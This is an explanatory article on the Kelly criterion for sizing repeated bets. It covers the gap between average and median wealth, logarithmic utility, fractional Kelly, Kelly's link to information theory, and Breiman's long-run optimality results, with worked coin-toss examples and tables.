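# The Kelly criterion, growth-rate maximization and the risk attitudes that competition favours

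## Repeated bets, average wealth and typical wealth

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet when more bets will follow. The bettor stakes the share that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth after the bet. Over a long run of similar, independent bets, that share makes wealth compound at the fastest rate. Kelly (1956), a researcher at Bell Labs, introduced the rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, where he imagined a gambler receiving early word of results over a noisy wire. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, the mathematician Thorp (2006) recalls hearing of Kelly's paper from Claude Shannon in 1960, using the rule to size bets while counting cards at blackjack, and later applying it in the securities markets.

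The alternative is to choose the stake that gives the highest average wealth. Economists call an agent that does this risk-neutral, or an expected-value maximizer. Over a series of bets, the two aims require very different stakes, though maximizing average wealth seems hard to fault on a single favourable bet. The same arithmetic explains the difference for anything that stakes part of what it has and carries the result forward, such as a gambler, an investment fund, a line of organisms or a trading program.

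### Staking everything and staking a fifth

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Each round, an agent may bet any part of its wealth on heads at even money, so it gains the amount it bet if the coin lands heads and loses that amount otherwise. The flips are independent, and the agent carries its wealth from each round into the next.

An agent that maximizes average wealth stakes everything in every round. Each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average (0.6 × 2), so each unit held back lowers expected wealth by 0.2 units. This holds in the last round and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. After ten rounds, the all-in bettor has on average 1.2^10, or about 6.19, times the starting wealth. The bettor has a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of winning all ten bets and ending with 1,024 times the starting wealth, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

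A second bettor stakes 20% of current wealth each round, the share the Kelly rule gives for this coin. A win multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, for an average factor of 1.04. After ten rounds, average wealth is 1.48 times the starting amount. The median, the middle outcome when all possible results are put in order, is six wins and four losses, which multiplies wealth by 1.2^6 × 0.8^4, or about 1.22. This bettor finishes with more than the starting amount 63% of the time, and even ten straight losses would leave about 11% of it.

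Over 100 rounds the contrast becomes absurd.

| | Average wealth (start = 1) | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything, 10 rounds | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Stake 20%, 10 rounds | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% |
| Stake everything, 100 rounds | about 83 million | 0 | less than 1 in 10^22 |
| Stake 20%, 100 rounds | about 50 | 7.5 | 82% |

The all-in bettor's average of 83 million is correct, but it comes from multiplying a prize of about 10^30 times the starting wealth by a chance of winning so small that nobody will ever see it happen. The 20% bettor would hold the same amount after winning all 100 flips, since both figures are 1.2^100.

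Other coins behave the same way. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, the statistician Ferguson considers a bet offered once a day for 20 days, with a two-thirds chance of winning each time. Staking everything every day multiplies the starting fortune by 315 on average, but carries a 99.97% chance of ending with nothing.

Real people sometimes bet this way too. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) reports an experiment in which 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, each received $25 and had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with these odds. The players knew the odds, and the experimenters capped the payout at $250. In simulations, a player who bet any constant share between 10% and 20% of the bankroll reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% went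 bust. Eighteen bet their whole bankroll on a single flip at some point. These all-in bets are poor evidence that people are risk-neutral, because the average stake was only 15% of the bankroll, many players raised their bets after losing, and two-thirds bet on tails at least once. The results suggest that betting a constant share of the bankroll does not come naturally, even to people with some training in finance.

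### Why average and typical wealth separate

Ruin explains what happens to the all-in bettor, but not the whole gap between average and typical wealth. The 20% bettor never goes broke, yet after 100 rounds average wealth is nearly seven times the median.

Two rounds are enough to see the cause. The 20% bettor ends with 1.44 after two wins (36% of the time), 0.96 after a win and a loss in either order (48%), and 0.64 after two losses (16%). The average is 1.08, while the median is 0.96, slightly less than the bettor began with. A win followed by a loss leaves a net loss because the loss takes a fifth of a larger sum. Two wins add more (0.44) than two losses take away (0.36) because the second win pays on a larger stake. Compounding stretches the upper end of the range and squeezes the lower end towards zero, and the few results at the upper end raise the average without changing the median.

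In general, a bettor who stakes a share f of wealth and wins K of n rounds ends with

wealth after n rounds = starting wealth × (1 + f)^K × (1 − f)^(n − K).

This is a product, and the law of large numbers, which makes averages settle down over many trials, applies to sums. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: each win adds ln(1 + f) and each loss adds ln(1 − f), which is a negative number. The average of these steps per round does settle down, and the value it settles to is the growth rate,

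g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

For a 20% stake the growth rate is 0.0201, so typical wealth compounds at about 2% a round, while average wealth compounds at 4%. The gap between them widens with each round. Haghani and Dewey calculate that 300 flips without a cap would turn $25 into $3,220,637 on average and $10,504 at the median.

Marsili, Maslov and Zhang show in *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* that this gap appears whenever random factors multiply: the average always grows faster than the median, and the extra growth comes from extremely rare events. If the logarithm of wealth moves in normally distributed steps, the gap between the two growth rates is half the variance of a step. For the 20% bettor, that formula gives 0.0197 a round, close to the true figure of 0.0191. After 100 rounds of the coin example, more than half of this bettor's average wealth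 comes from the roughly 4% of sequences with at least 69 wins. A single bettor has about an 18% chance of beating the average.

None of this happens when the stakes are fixed sums. Kelly's example was a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and who may not reinvest his winnings. If he bets the whole dollar on the 60% coin every week, his average and median gains over 100 weeks are both $20, the result of 60 wins and 40 losses. If he bets only 20 cents a week, both fall to $4. Wins and losses add instead of multiplying, a loss doesn't reduce the next week's stake, and the law of large numbers applies directly to money. The larger bet comes out ahead if more than half the tosses are heads, which has a probability of about 97% over 100 weeks. Kelly therefore advised this gambler to maximize his expected winnings on each bet, and noted that with probability one he would get ahead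 of anyone who divided the dollar differently.

Whether it pays to stake everything on the same coin therefore depends on whether the result of one bet limits the size of the next. Real fortunes fall in between, since people earn wages and spend money as well as reinvest it, but *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that compounding is usually the closer description. It points out that a gain of $10,000 is not equally likely for a rich and a poor investor, whereas it would be if stakes were fixed sums, and that an investor who reaches zero has nothing left to bet.

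### Utility and attitudes to risk

These figures describe what happens to the two bettors. They do not yet say which of them chose better, because that depends on what the bettor wants from wealth. Economists express such wants with a utility function, which assigns a number u(w) to each level of wealth w. The agent then ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities:

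expected utility = p1 × u(w1) + p2 × u(w2) + …

A risk-neutral agent has u(w) = w, so every extra unit of wealth is worth as much to it as the one before. It will stake everything on the 60% coin every time it can.

The idea that people do not value money in this way is much older than Kelly's rule. The Swiss mathematician Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a translation of a Latin paper of 1738, asked his readers to imagine a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The price of a thing is the same for everyone, he reasoned, but its utility depends on who is getting it. He then proposed that a small gain adds utility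 in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Adding up many such small gains gives the logarithm,

u(w) = ln w,

up to a constant. With this function, going from 100 ducats to 200 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Bernoulli derived from the formula a practical rule that values a gamble by the geometric mean of the possible levels of final wealth (the product of those levels, each raised to the power of its probability) instead of their ordinary average. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin, each holds a position worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats, so each loses about 13 ducats by agreeing to play. A player with 200 ducats who makes the same bet loses only about six. Bernoulli added that the ordinary average is close enough for someone whose wealth is vast compared with the stakes.

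Under Bernoulli's rule, staking 20% of wealth on one toss of the 60% coin is worth 1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4, or 1.02 times current wealth. Staking everything is worth nothing, because a loss would leave the bettor with zero. Bernoulli wrote that a man who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the prize.

Logarithmic utility is one attitude to risk among many, and economists place it on a scale called relative risk aversion:

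relative risk aversion = −w × u″(w) / u′(w).

Here u′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of wealth, and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. Meyer and Meyer describe the measure as the percentage change in marginal utility divided by the percentage change in the outcome. The minus sign makes the number positive for cautious agents. The measure derives from Pratt (2013), *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper that also treated risks as proportions of total assets. A risk-neutral agent scores 0 and an agent with logarithmic utility scores 1 at every level of wealth. If an agent's score is the same at all levels of wealth, it determines the share of wealth the agent stakes on the 60% coin, which is about 10% for a score of 2 and about 38% for a score of 0.5.

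The stake that maximizes expected logarithmic utility also maximizes the growth rate, since the growth rate is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth per round. This coincidence has caused much confusion. Bernoulli used the logarithm to describe how much people value money. Kelly wrote that he used it because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and that his choice had nothing to do with the value his gambler placed on money. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, credit Kelly with foreseeing that economists, who knew logarithmic utility well, would wrongly think his result depended on it.

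### Three questions about the same rule

Much of the later argument about the Kelly rule confuses three questions, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

The question of which rule ends up richest is mathematical once "richest" is defined. In *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation*, Velegol and Bishop (2024) work out the best stake for several targets. They find that a bettor who wants the highest mean wealth should bet everything, while one who wants the highest median should bet the Kelly share. Over short runs, an optimist who aims at a good outcome should stake more than a pessimist who guards against a bad one. Ethier (2004) also shows that Kelly's system maximizes the median. Kelly himself claimed that in an endless game, a gambler who stakes the Kelly share will, with probability one, get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed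 share and stay ahead. Leo Breiman extended this result to a much wider class of strategies in *Optimal Gambling Systems* (1961).

Which rule an agent should follow is a separate question. Kelly conceded that if play stops after a set number of bets, the choice depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. The economist Samuelson (2011) went further in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979. He granted that over enough plays the log maximizer will almost certainly end up richer than someone who acts on his own tastes for risk, but denied that this was a reason to give up those tastes.

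A separate question is which betting rule survives competition, regardless of what anyone prefers or ought to do. Traders who lose their capital stop trading, and organisms that leave no offspring drop out of the population. In the biological models that *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes, the counterpart of Kelly's gambler is a whole lineage, which spreads its bets over the environments it may meet. A lineage can have many members, and their luck may differ. If each member flips its own coin, the lineage receives the average of all the flips, so average wealth may matter again, even though it is of little use to a lone bettor.

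## How the Kelly rule sets the size of a bet

The 20% stake on the 60% coin comes from maximizing the growth rate. For any even-money bet that wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, the growth rate at a stake of f is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

A slightly larger stake adds to the gain from a win and to the damage from a loss. The derivative gives the net effect:

g′(f) = p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = (p − q − f) / ((1 + f)(1 − f)).

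This is positive as long as f is smaller than p − q and negative once f is larger, so growth has a single peak at

f* = p − q.

For the 60% coin that is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20%.

Many bets do not pay even money. If a winning bet returns a profit of b units for each unit staked, the first term becomes p ln(1 + bf), and the same steps lead to

f* = (bp − q)/b.

The numerator is the average profit per unit staked, which gamblers call the edge, and b is the odds. The Kelly stake is therefore the edge divided by the odds, and it is zero when there is no edge. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time and pays 2 to 1 has the same edge as the 60% coin, 0.2, but the Kelly stake is only 10% of the bankroll because the profit comes from rarer and larger wins.

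The table shows what other stakes do on the 60% coin.

| Stake | Growth rate per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Average wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.4 | 339 |
| 39% | about 0 | about 1 | about 1,800 |
| 50% | −3.4% | 0.03 | about 13,800 |

In the table, average wealth keeps rising with the stake, while median wealth peaks at a stake of 20% and then falls. Above a stake of about 39%, the bettor's typical wealth shrinks over time, although every bet is favourable. Thorp states that above this threshold, wealth eventually falls below any positive amount and stays there, with probability one. Exactly at the threshold, it swings without limit between very large and very small values. A smaller edge narrows the range of stakes that let wealth grow. For a coin that wins 53% of the time, the best stake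 is 6% and the threshold is just under 12%. Even at the best stake, the bankroll takes about 385 rounds to double.

The stake also depends on what else the bettor has at risk. Someone who bets at the same time on two independent coins, each with a 60% chance of winning, should stake about 19% of their wealth on each, by Thorp's formulas. If the two coins always land the same way, they amount to one bet, and the stake on each drops to 10%. If they never both lose, the bettor should stake half of their wealth on each.

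### Kelly's gambler with a private wire

Kelly was trying to solve a problem about communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information and proved that a sender with a suitable code can transmit binary digits at that rate with as few errors as desired. Engineers suspected that the rate was meaningful even where nobody used a code, as in radar. One could assign a penalty to each kind of error, but then the value of the channel would depend on the penalties chosen. Kelly looked instead for a situation in which the receiver profits directly from the messages.

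His gambler learns the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams over a private wire, early enough to bet at even money. If the wire never errs, he stakes everything and doubles his money each time. If it is right only 60% of the time, he faces the same problem as the bettor with the 60% coin. With logarithms to base 2, his highest possible growth rate is

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q,

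where p is now the chance that the wire is right. This is also Shannon's formula for the rate of transmission over such a wire. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits per game, which is the growth rate of 2.0% in other units. One that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, justifies a stake of 80%, and lets wealth grow by about 44% a game.

The result extends to races with many runners. The gambler divides his whole wealth among the horses, giving each a share equal to its probability of winning given the message. The bets partly cancel, so he does not risk losing everything. For example, putting 60% of wealth on heads and 40% on tails at even money leaves a bettor with 1.2 or 0.8 times his starting wealth, the same as staking 20% on heads. When the odds are fair, so that each horse pays the reciprocal of its probability before the message arrives, the growth rate again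 equals the information the wire carries.

The cancelling no longer works when the track keeps part of the pool, so the gambler must hold some money back. Kelly worked out how much and found that the best plan can include bets that lose money on average. Suppose horse A wins 60% of the time and returns 2 units per unit staked, B wins 30% and returns 3, and C wins 10% and returns 5. Only A is a favourable bet, but Kelly's procedure puts 30% of wealth on A and 10% on B, and keeps 60% in hand. The bet on B loses a tenth of its stake on average, but it can pay when A loses, and this insurance raises the growth rate from 2.0% to 2.7%.

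### The market's error and the bettor's error

If the bookmaker takes no cut, the odds amount to a set of probabilities: a horse that returns 4 units per unit staked has an implied probability of one in four. Write p for the true probability of each outcome, m for the probability implied by the odds, and a for the share of wealth the bettor places on it. When an outcome occurs, wealth multiplies by a/m, so the growth rate is the sum over outcomes of p ln(a/m). Splitting that logarithm in two gives

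growth rate = Σ p ln(p/m) − Σ p ln(p/a).

Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets agree and positive otherwise. The first sum is the market's distance from the truth, which the bettor cannot change. The second is the bettor's distance from the truth, which is zero when the bettor's shares match the true probabilities. Kelly's gambler therefore ignores the posted odds when he places his bets, a result Kelly marked with an exclamation point. The odds determine how much he earns, and any departure from fair odds helps him.

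On the 60% coin at even money, the market implies a probability of 50%, which is a distance of 0.0201 from the truth. The wealth of a bettor who knows the true probability grows at that rate each round. A bettor who believes heads has a 65% chance is 0.0054 from the truth, so wealth grows at the difference, 0.0147 a round. One who believes 70% splits wealth 70 to 30 between heads and tails, which amounts to a 40% stake on heads. This bettor is 0.0226 from the truth, farther than the market, so wealth shrinks by about 0.24% a round. The bettor was right that heads was underpriced but still loses money, because wealth grows under the rule only when the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

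### Investments and the penalty for doubling the stake

A share price can move by any amount, so an investor has no single pair of odds to put into the formula. Thorp derives a version for prices that move continuously. Let μ be the average yearly return on a risky asset, σ² the variance of that return, r the interest rate on cash, and f the share of wealth in the asset. Then

g(f) = r + f(μ − r) − f²σ²/2,

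which peaks at

f* = (μ − r)/σ².

The best position is the excess return divided by the variance. Brockwell (2023) points out in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* that Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method, a standard way of weighing average return against risk, prescribes the same leverage.

The equation also shows why overbetting reduces growth. The benefit of a position, f(μ − r), rises in proportion to its size, but the loss from volatility, f²σ²/2, rises with the square. At the Kelly stake, the loss is half the benefit. Doubling the stake doubles the benefit and quadruples the loss, so the two cancel. An investor at twice the Kelly stake therefore has large swings in wealth but only the growth rate of cash. A fraction c of the Kelly stake earns c(2 − c) of the maximum growth above cash, so half the stake keeps three-quarters of it. The coin comes close to this pattern, with growth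 falling to zero at a stake of 39% instead of 40%.

For the S&P 500, Thorp uses rough figures of 11% for the return, 15% for the standard deviation and 6% for the interest rate. The formula then gives a position of 2.22 times the investor's wealth, which means borrowing more than the investor owns. Growth would rise from 9.9% a year without borrowing to 11.6%, while the standard deviation of growth would rise from 15% to 33%. If the investor has to pay 8% on the loan instead of 6%, the best position falls by two-fifths, to 1.33 times wealth.

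### Misjudged odds and fractional Kelly

A bettor may know the odds in a casino but has to estimate them in most other settings. Thorp compares the results when the true excess return is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the estimate. In the table, 1 is the growth above cash that the investor expects from the full Kelly stake.

| True edge compared with the estimate | Half the Kelly stake | Full Kelly stake | 1.5 times the Kelly stake |
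|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| As estimated | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 times as large | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

An investor who believes the edge is twice its true size and stakes the full Kelly amount gets no growth. Half that stake would maximize growth. This is the usual argument for fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed fraction of the amount the rule prescribes.

The argument for betting less also requires that estimates of the edge tend to be too high. Each column of the table averages to its middle entry, so if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, full Kelly still has the highest expected growth. The same holds exactly for coins. At any given stake, expected growth depends linearly on the probability of heads, so a bettor who thinks a coin equally likely to be a 50% coin or a 70% coin should stake 20%, as on a known 60% coin. Uncertainty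 alone is therefore no reason to bet less. Thorp gives several reasons to expect overestimates in the securities markets: investors find patterns in old data that were partly accidental, exceptional returns tend to drift back towards the average, and a system that works attracts money that reduces its advantage.

The career of the gambler Bill Benter shows how much the Kelly rule depends on accurate probability estimates. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* (2018), he wrote software to predict horse races in Hong Kong and adapted Kelly's method to size his bets, using the model's predictions in place of the private wire. By the end of the first season, in 1986, he and his partner Alan Woods had lost $120,000 of their $150,000. One of the article's examples shows how such a loss can happen. If a horse pays 4 to 1 and the model estimates its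 chance of winning at one in three, the Kelly stake is a sixth of the bankroll. If the true chance is only one in five, as the odds imply, betting that stake over many races shrinks wealth by more than 4% a race.

Benter later started from the public odds and used his model to refine them. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that this was his most important innovation, and that he won about $3 million in the 1990–91 season. The divergence formula suggests why it helped, since a bettor who starts from the market's probabilities and changes them only on good evidence is less likely to end up further from the truth than the market. To profit, Benter's estimates had to be enough better than the market's to overcome the Hong Kong Jockey Club's share, which was about 17% of the money staked.

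Fractional Kelly has a second justification that does not depend on errors at all: the full stake makes for a rough ride. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a forum post, notes that three tails in a row, which come about once in 24 flips of the 60% coin, cut a full-Kelly bettor's wealth by half. In the continuous model, Thorp finds that the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting wealth is

x^(2/c − 1)

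for someone who stakes a fraction c of the Kelly amount, with interest left out. A full-Kelly bettor has a one-in-two chance of losing half the starting capital at some point. At half Kelly it is one in eight. The chance of doubling the money before halving it rises from two-thirds to eight-ninths. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knew of preferred half Kelly or something near it, and gladly gave up a quarter of their growth.

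In 1994 Thorp staked $50,000 on a sports betting system. He sized the bets by the Kelly rule but deliberately used low estimates of the edge, because overbetting does more harm than underbetting. After 101 days the profit was $123,000, compared with an expected profit of about $89,000. He attributed part of the difference to the cautious estimates and said some of it might be luck.

An agent who prefers half Kelly even when the odds are certain is more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies. *The Capital Growth Theory of Investment Part I* shows that for lognormal assets, those whose log returns follow a normal distribution, staking a fraction c of the Kelly amount is exactly optimal for someone with a relative risk aversion of 1/c. Half Kelly therefore suits someone with a relative risk aversion of 2.

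### Does the rule overbet when returns are not lognormal?

Cherubini (2025) argues in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk* that the Kelly rule maximizes the average growth rate only if log returns are normally distributed, and that otherwise it stakes too much even when the investor knows the odds. This would undermine the rule in most markets, since extreme returns are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

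His model gives each period a random "clock". Some trading days are busier than others, so the log return in a period is a normal random step multiplied by a random amount of elapsed market time, which averages one. Cherubini then replaces the logarithm in the growth rate with another function, derived from the distribution of the clock. For a clock with a gamma distribution (a common model for positive random quantities) and variance θ, a bet that multiplies wealth by R counts as

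(1 − R^(−θ))/θ

instead of ln R. On a coin that wins 53% of the time, with θ = 0.5, the new criterion peaks at a stake of about 4%, against 6% for the Kelly rule, and reaches zero at about 8% instead of 12%.

The new function is the utility function of an agent with a constant relative risk aversion of 1 + θ, here 1.5. Such an agent stakes less than an agent with logarithmic utility. Carr and Cherubini (2022), who introduced the method in *Generalized Compounding and Growth Optimal Portfolios Reconciling Kelly and Samuelson*, acknowledge that their criterion mimics power utility, with the variance of the clock as its parameter.

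The ordinary growth rate is unaffected. A coin bet has only two outcomes, so its returns are far from lognormal, but by the law of large numbers its growth rate is still g(f), whatever clock times the tosses. On the 53% coin, the 4% stake compounds at 0.16% a round and the 6% stake at 0.18%. A real clock doesn't change the ranking either. If its ticks are independent, identically distributed and unrelated to the steps, the average log return over many periods settles at the average step, because busy and quiet days even out. Finkelstein and Whitley had already extended Kelly's and Breiman's optimality results to any independent, identically distributed returns with a finite mean, provided that no one can lose more than they invest.

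The difference arises because Cherubini averages wealth over the possible clocks before converting it to a rate, and then treats each actual payoff as if it were such an average. His paper therefore shows that a different criterion leads to smaller bets, not that the Kelly rule fails to maximize growth. With the clock variances he cites for American stock indexes, from 0.38 to 0.73, his criterion leads to stakes of roughly 58% to 72% of the Kelly amount. Many practitioners stake close to that much, but the reason for doing so has to be caution or doubt about the estimates.

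The shortcut formula, excess return divided by variance, is unreliable when returns are extreme because it assumes that prices never jump. Thorp applies it to Berkshire Hathaway with a 20% return, a 15% standard deviation and 6% interest, which gives a position of 6.22 times the investor's wealth. He advises against such leverage and recalls that the S&P 500 fell 23% in one day in October 1987. A fall of that size wipes out anyone whose position exceeds about 4.3 times their wealth. The exact rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth over all possible returns, never allows a position that could lose everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

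## In what sense the Kelly rule wins in the long run

The law of large numbers is enough to show that the Kelly stake outgrows any other fixed stake, but not that it outgrows a strategy that varies the stake, for instance by betting more after a loss or less once ahead. Growth rates are also a coarse way to compare two bettors. Finkelstein and Whitley compare a fortune that stays at 1 with one that reaches e^√n after n rounds. Both have a long-run growth rate of zero, yet after 10,000 rounds the second is more than 10^43 times as large.

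Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, therefore compared the fortunes themselves. In his model, the same game is played in independent rounds, each with finitely many possible outcomes. The bettor knows the probabilities and the odds, can divide money as finely as needed, and cannot lose more than the stake. The bets do not affect the odds. A strategy can be any rule that chooses the next bets from past results.

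Breiman proved two main results about the Kelly bettor in this model:

- The ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of any essentially different bettor tends to infinity almost surely, that is, with probability one.
- If the game is favourable, the expected time to reach a wealth goal is shortest under the Kelly rule, in the limit as the goal becomes more distant.

A rival is "essentially different" if its shortfalls add up to infinity. Its shortfall in each round is the highest growth rate the game allows minus the expected change in the logarithm of the rival's wealth, given the results so far.

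On the 60% coin, a bettor who always stakes 10% has a shortfall of about 0.005 in every round, so the total shortfall is infinite. A bettor who stakes 90% in the first round and 20% in every later round has a shortfall only in the first. This bettor wins the first toss with probability 0.6 and then stays 58% richer than the Kelly bettor forever.

Near the best stake, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the distance from it. Suppose a rival stakes 20% plus an excess that shrinks each round. If the excess in round k is 10%/k, the shortfalls have a finite sum and the ratio of the two fortunes converges to a finite, positive value. If the excess is 10%/√k, the sum is infinite and the ratio of the rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's tends to zero, even though the rival's stake still approaches 20% and its long-run growth rate equals the Kelly bettor's.

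Breiman's ratio theorem also leaves out strategies that can lose everything in a single round. Finkelstein and Whitley describe a bettor who stakes everything on the first toss and then follows the Kelly rule. After that toss, the expected logarithm of this bettor's wealth is minus infinity, infinitely below that of someone who used the Kelly rule from the start. Yet with probability 0.6 the bettor wins the toss and remains two-thirds richer than that person forever.

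### Why no rival can outgrow it

The proof rests on one quantity, the rival's wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's. If a rival stakes a share f on the 60% coin, this ratio is multiplied by (1 + f)/1.2 after heads and by (1 − f)/0.8 after tails. Its expected factor is

0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = 0.5 × (1 + f) + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 1.

The rival's stake cancels out, so the expected ratio of the rival's wealth to Kelly wealth after one round is exactly one, whether the rival bets nothing, 10% or everything. Dividing by Kelly wealth has the same effect as replacing the 60% coin with a fair one, on which no stake has an edge. This holds in every round, even if the rival chooses each stake after seeing the earlier tosses, so the expected ratio is still one after any number of rounds.

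In other games the expected ratio is at most one. Let V* and V be the factors by which the Kelly bettor and the rival multiply their wealth in a round. Someone who put a small share ε of their money into the rival's bets and the rest into the Kelly bets would multiply it by (1 − ε)V* + εV. This mixture cannot have a higher expected logarithm than V* alone, because the Kelly bets already maximize it. Subtracting the logarithm of V* gives

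E[ln(1 + ε(V/V* − 1))] ≤ 0.

When ε is tiny, ln(1 + x) is close to x, so the expected value of V/V* − 1 cannot be positive, which means that E[V/V*] ≤ 1.

Since this average is at most one, Markov's inequality implies that the chance that the rival has at least c times the Kelly bettor's wealth after a given round is at most 1/c. For example, the rival can't have at least 10 times as much with a probability above 1/10, because the ratio of their wealth is never negative and its average would then exceed one.

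The bar can also rise with the number of rounds, n, if we set c = e^(εn) for some small positive ε. With ε = 0.01, the rival's chance of clearing the bar in round 1,000 is less than 1 in 22,000. The chances for all rounds add up to a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result of probability theory, the rival almost surely clears the bar only finitely often. This holds for every positive ε, so no rival can sustain a higher growth rate than the Kelly bettor.

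Breiman showed that lucky runs cannot make up for an infinite total shortfall, so the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's tends to zero. For a rival who stakes a fixed fraction, the law of large numbers is enough to prove this. If the rival stakes 10%, the logarithm of the ratio falls by about 0.005 a round on average, so it tends to minus infinity.

### How a ratio can average one and still go to zero

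The all-in bettor is the simplest example. After ten rounds, this bettor has a 0.6% chance of having 165 times the Kelly bettor's wealth and otherwise has nothing, so the average ratio of their wealth is one. Each further round multiplies the possible ratio by 5/3 and its probability by 3/5, so the average stays at one while the chance of having any money approaches zero.

A 10% staker never goes broke, but the ratio behaves the same way. Heads multiplies it by 1.1/1.2, which equals 0.55/0.6, and tails by 0.9/0.8, which equals 0.45/0.4. Each factor is the probability of the result on a 55% coin divided by its probability on the 60% coin. Statisticians call the product of these factors a likelihood ratio and use it to judge which of two hypotheses fits the data better. As the number of tosses grows, the evidence against the 55% coin becomes overwhelming and the ratio goes to zero.

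Occasionally, though, a 60% coin produces only about 55% heads. The Kelly stake for a 55% coin is 10%, so in those sequences the 10% staker is far ahead. After 1,050 rounds, sequences with 55% heads or fewer contribute about half of the average ratio, but together they have only roughly a 1-in-2,000 chance of occurring.

Finkelstein and Whitley warn that an expected ratio of one or less does not prove that the Kelly rule does better on average, since by that standard every stake on the coin does equally well. The inverse ratio, Kelly wealth divided by the rival's wealth, is more informative. They show that its expected value is above one unless the two bettors' bets are equivalent. Against the 10% staker, this expected value rises by about 1% a round and reaches 2.7 after 100 rounds.

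### Returns that depend on the past

*Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) drops the assumption that returns are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which real returns rarely are. The investor maximizes the expected logarithm of the next return given everything known at the time, so the best portfolio can change from round to round. The expected ratio is still at most one, and the argument from Markov's inequality still holds, whatever the pattern of returns.

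For example, suppose a coin lands heads half the time overall but repeats its previous result with probability 0.6. A bettor who looks only at the overall frequency sees a fair coin and stakes nothing. The log-optimal bettor bets 20% of their wealth on a repeat of the last result each round, and their wealth grows at the same 2% a round as on the 60% coin.

The theorem has a weaker conclusion than Breiman's because it makes so few assumptions. It rules out a rival whose lead keeps growing exponentially, but does not show that the rival's relative wealth goes to zero. The log-optimal investor must also know the true probabilities given the past, and the rival must not have better information, such as tips from a private wire.

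Algoet and Cover found that the log-optimal investor's wealth grows at a constant long-run rate in markets that are stationary and ergodic, meaning that their statistical behaviour does not change over time and that one long history is enough to reveal it. In the long run, this investor does at least as well as one who remembers only the last k periods, and no better than one who knows the infinite past. As k increases, the growth rate of the investor with limited memory approaches that of the investor who knows the infinite past, so the log-optimal investor's rate, which lies between them, must equal that limit.

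### How long the long run is

None of these theorems gives the time the Kelly bettor needs to get ahead, but it is easy to calculate for two fixed stakes. Suppose the Kelly bettor stakes 20% of their wealth on each toss of the 60% coin and another bettor stakes 10%. Heads adds ln(1.2/1.1), or 0.087, to the logarithm of the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other's, and tails subtracts 0.118. The average step is 0.00509, with a standard deviation of 0.1003.

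After n rounds, the total has a mean of 0.00509n and a standard deviation of 0.1003√n, and its distribution is close to normal. The 20% staker is ahead with 95% probability once the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which requires

n = (1.645 × 0.1003 / 0.00509)² ≈ 1,050 rounds.

| Rounds | Chance that the 20% staker is ahead of the 10% staker | Median ratio of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
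| 1 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 10 | 63% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 70% | 1.7 |
| 500 | 87% | 13 |
| 1,050 | 95% | 210 |
| 2,100 | 99% | 44,000 |

By the time the lead is 95% certain, it is typically enormous. A bettor who plays once a month would wait 87 years for that certainty, and this coin has a much larger edge than most investments. On a coin that wins 53% of the time, the Kelly bettor needs about 12,000 rounds to be ahead of someone who stakes half as much with the same certainty. On the 60% coin, it takes almost as long to pull ahead of someone who bets too much as someone who stakes half the Kelly amount. The 20% staker needs about 1,020 rounds against a 30% staker.

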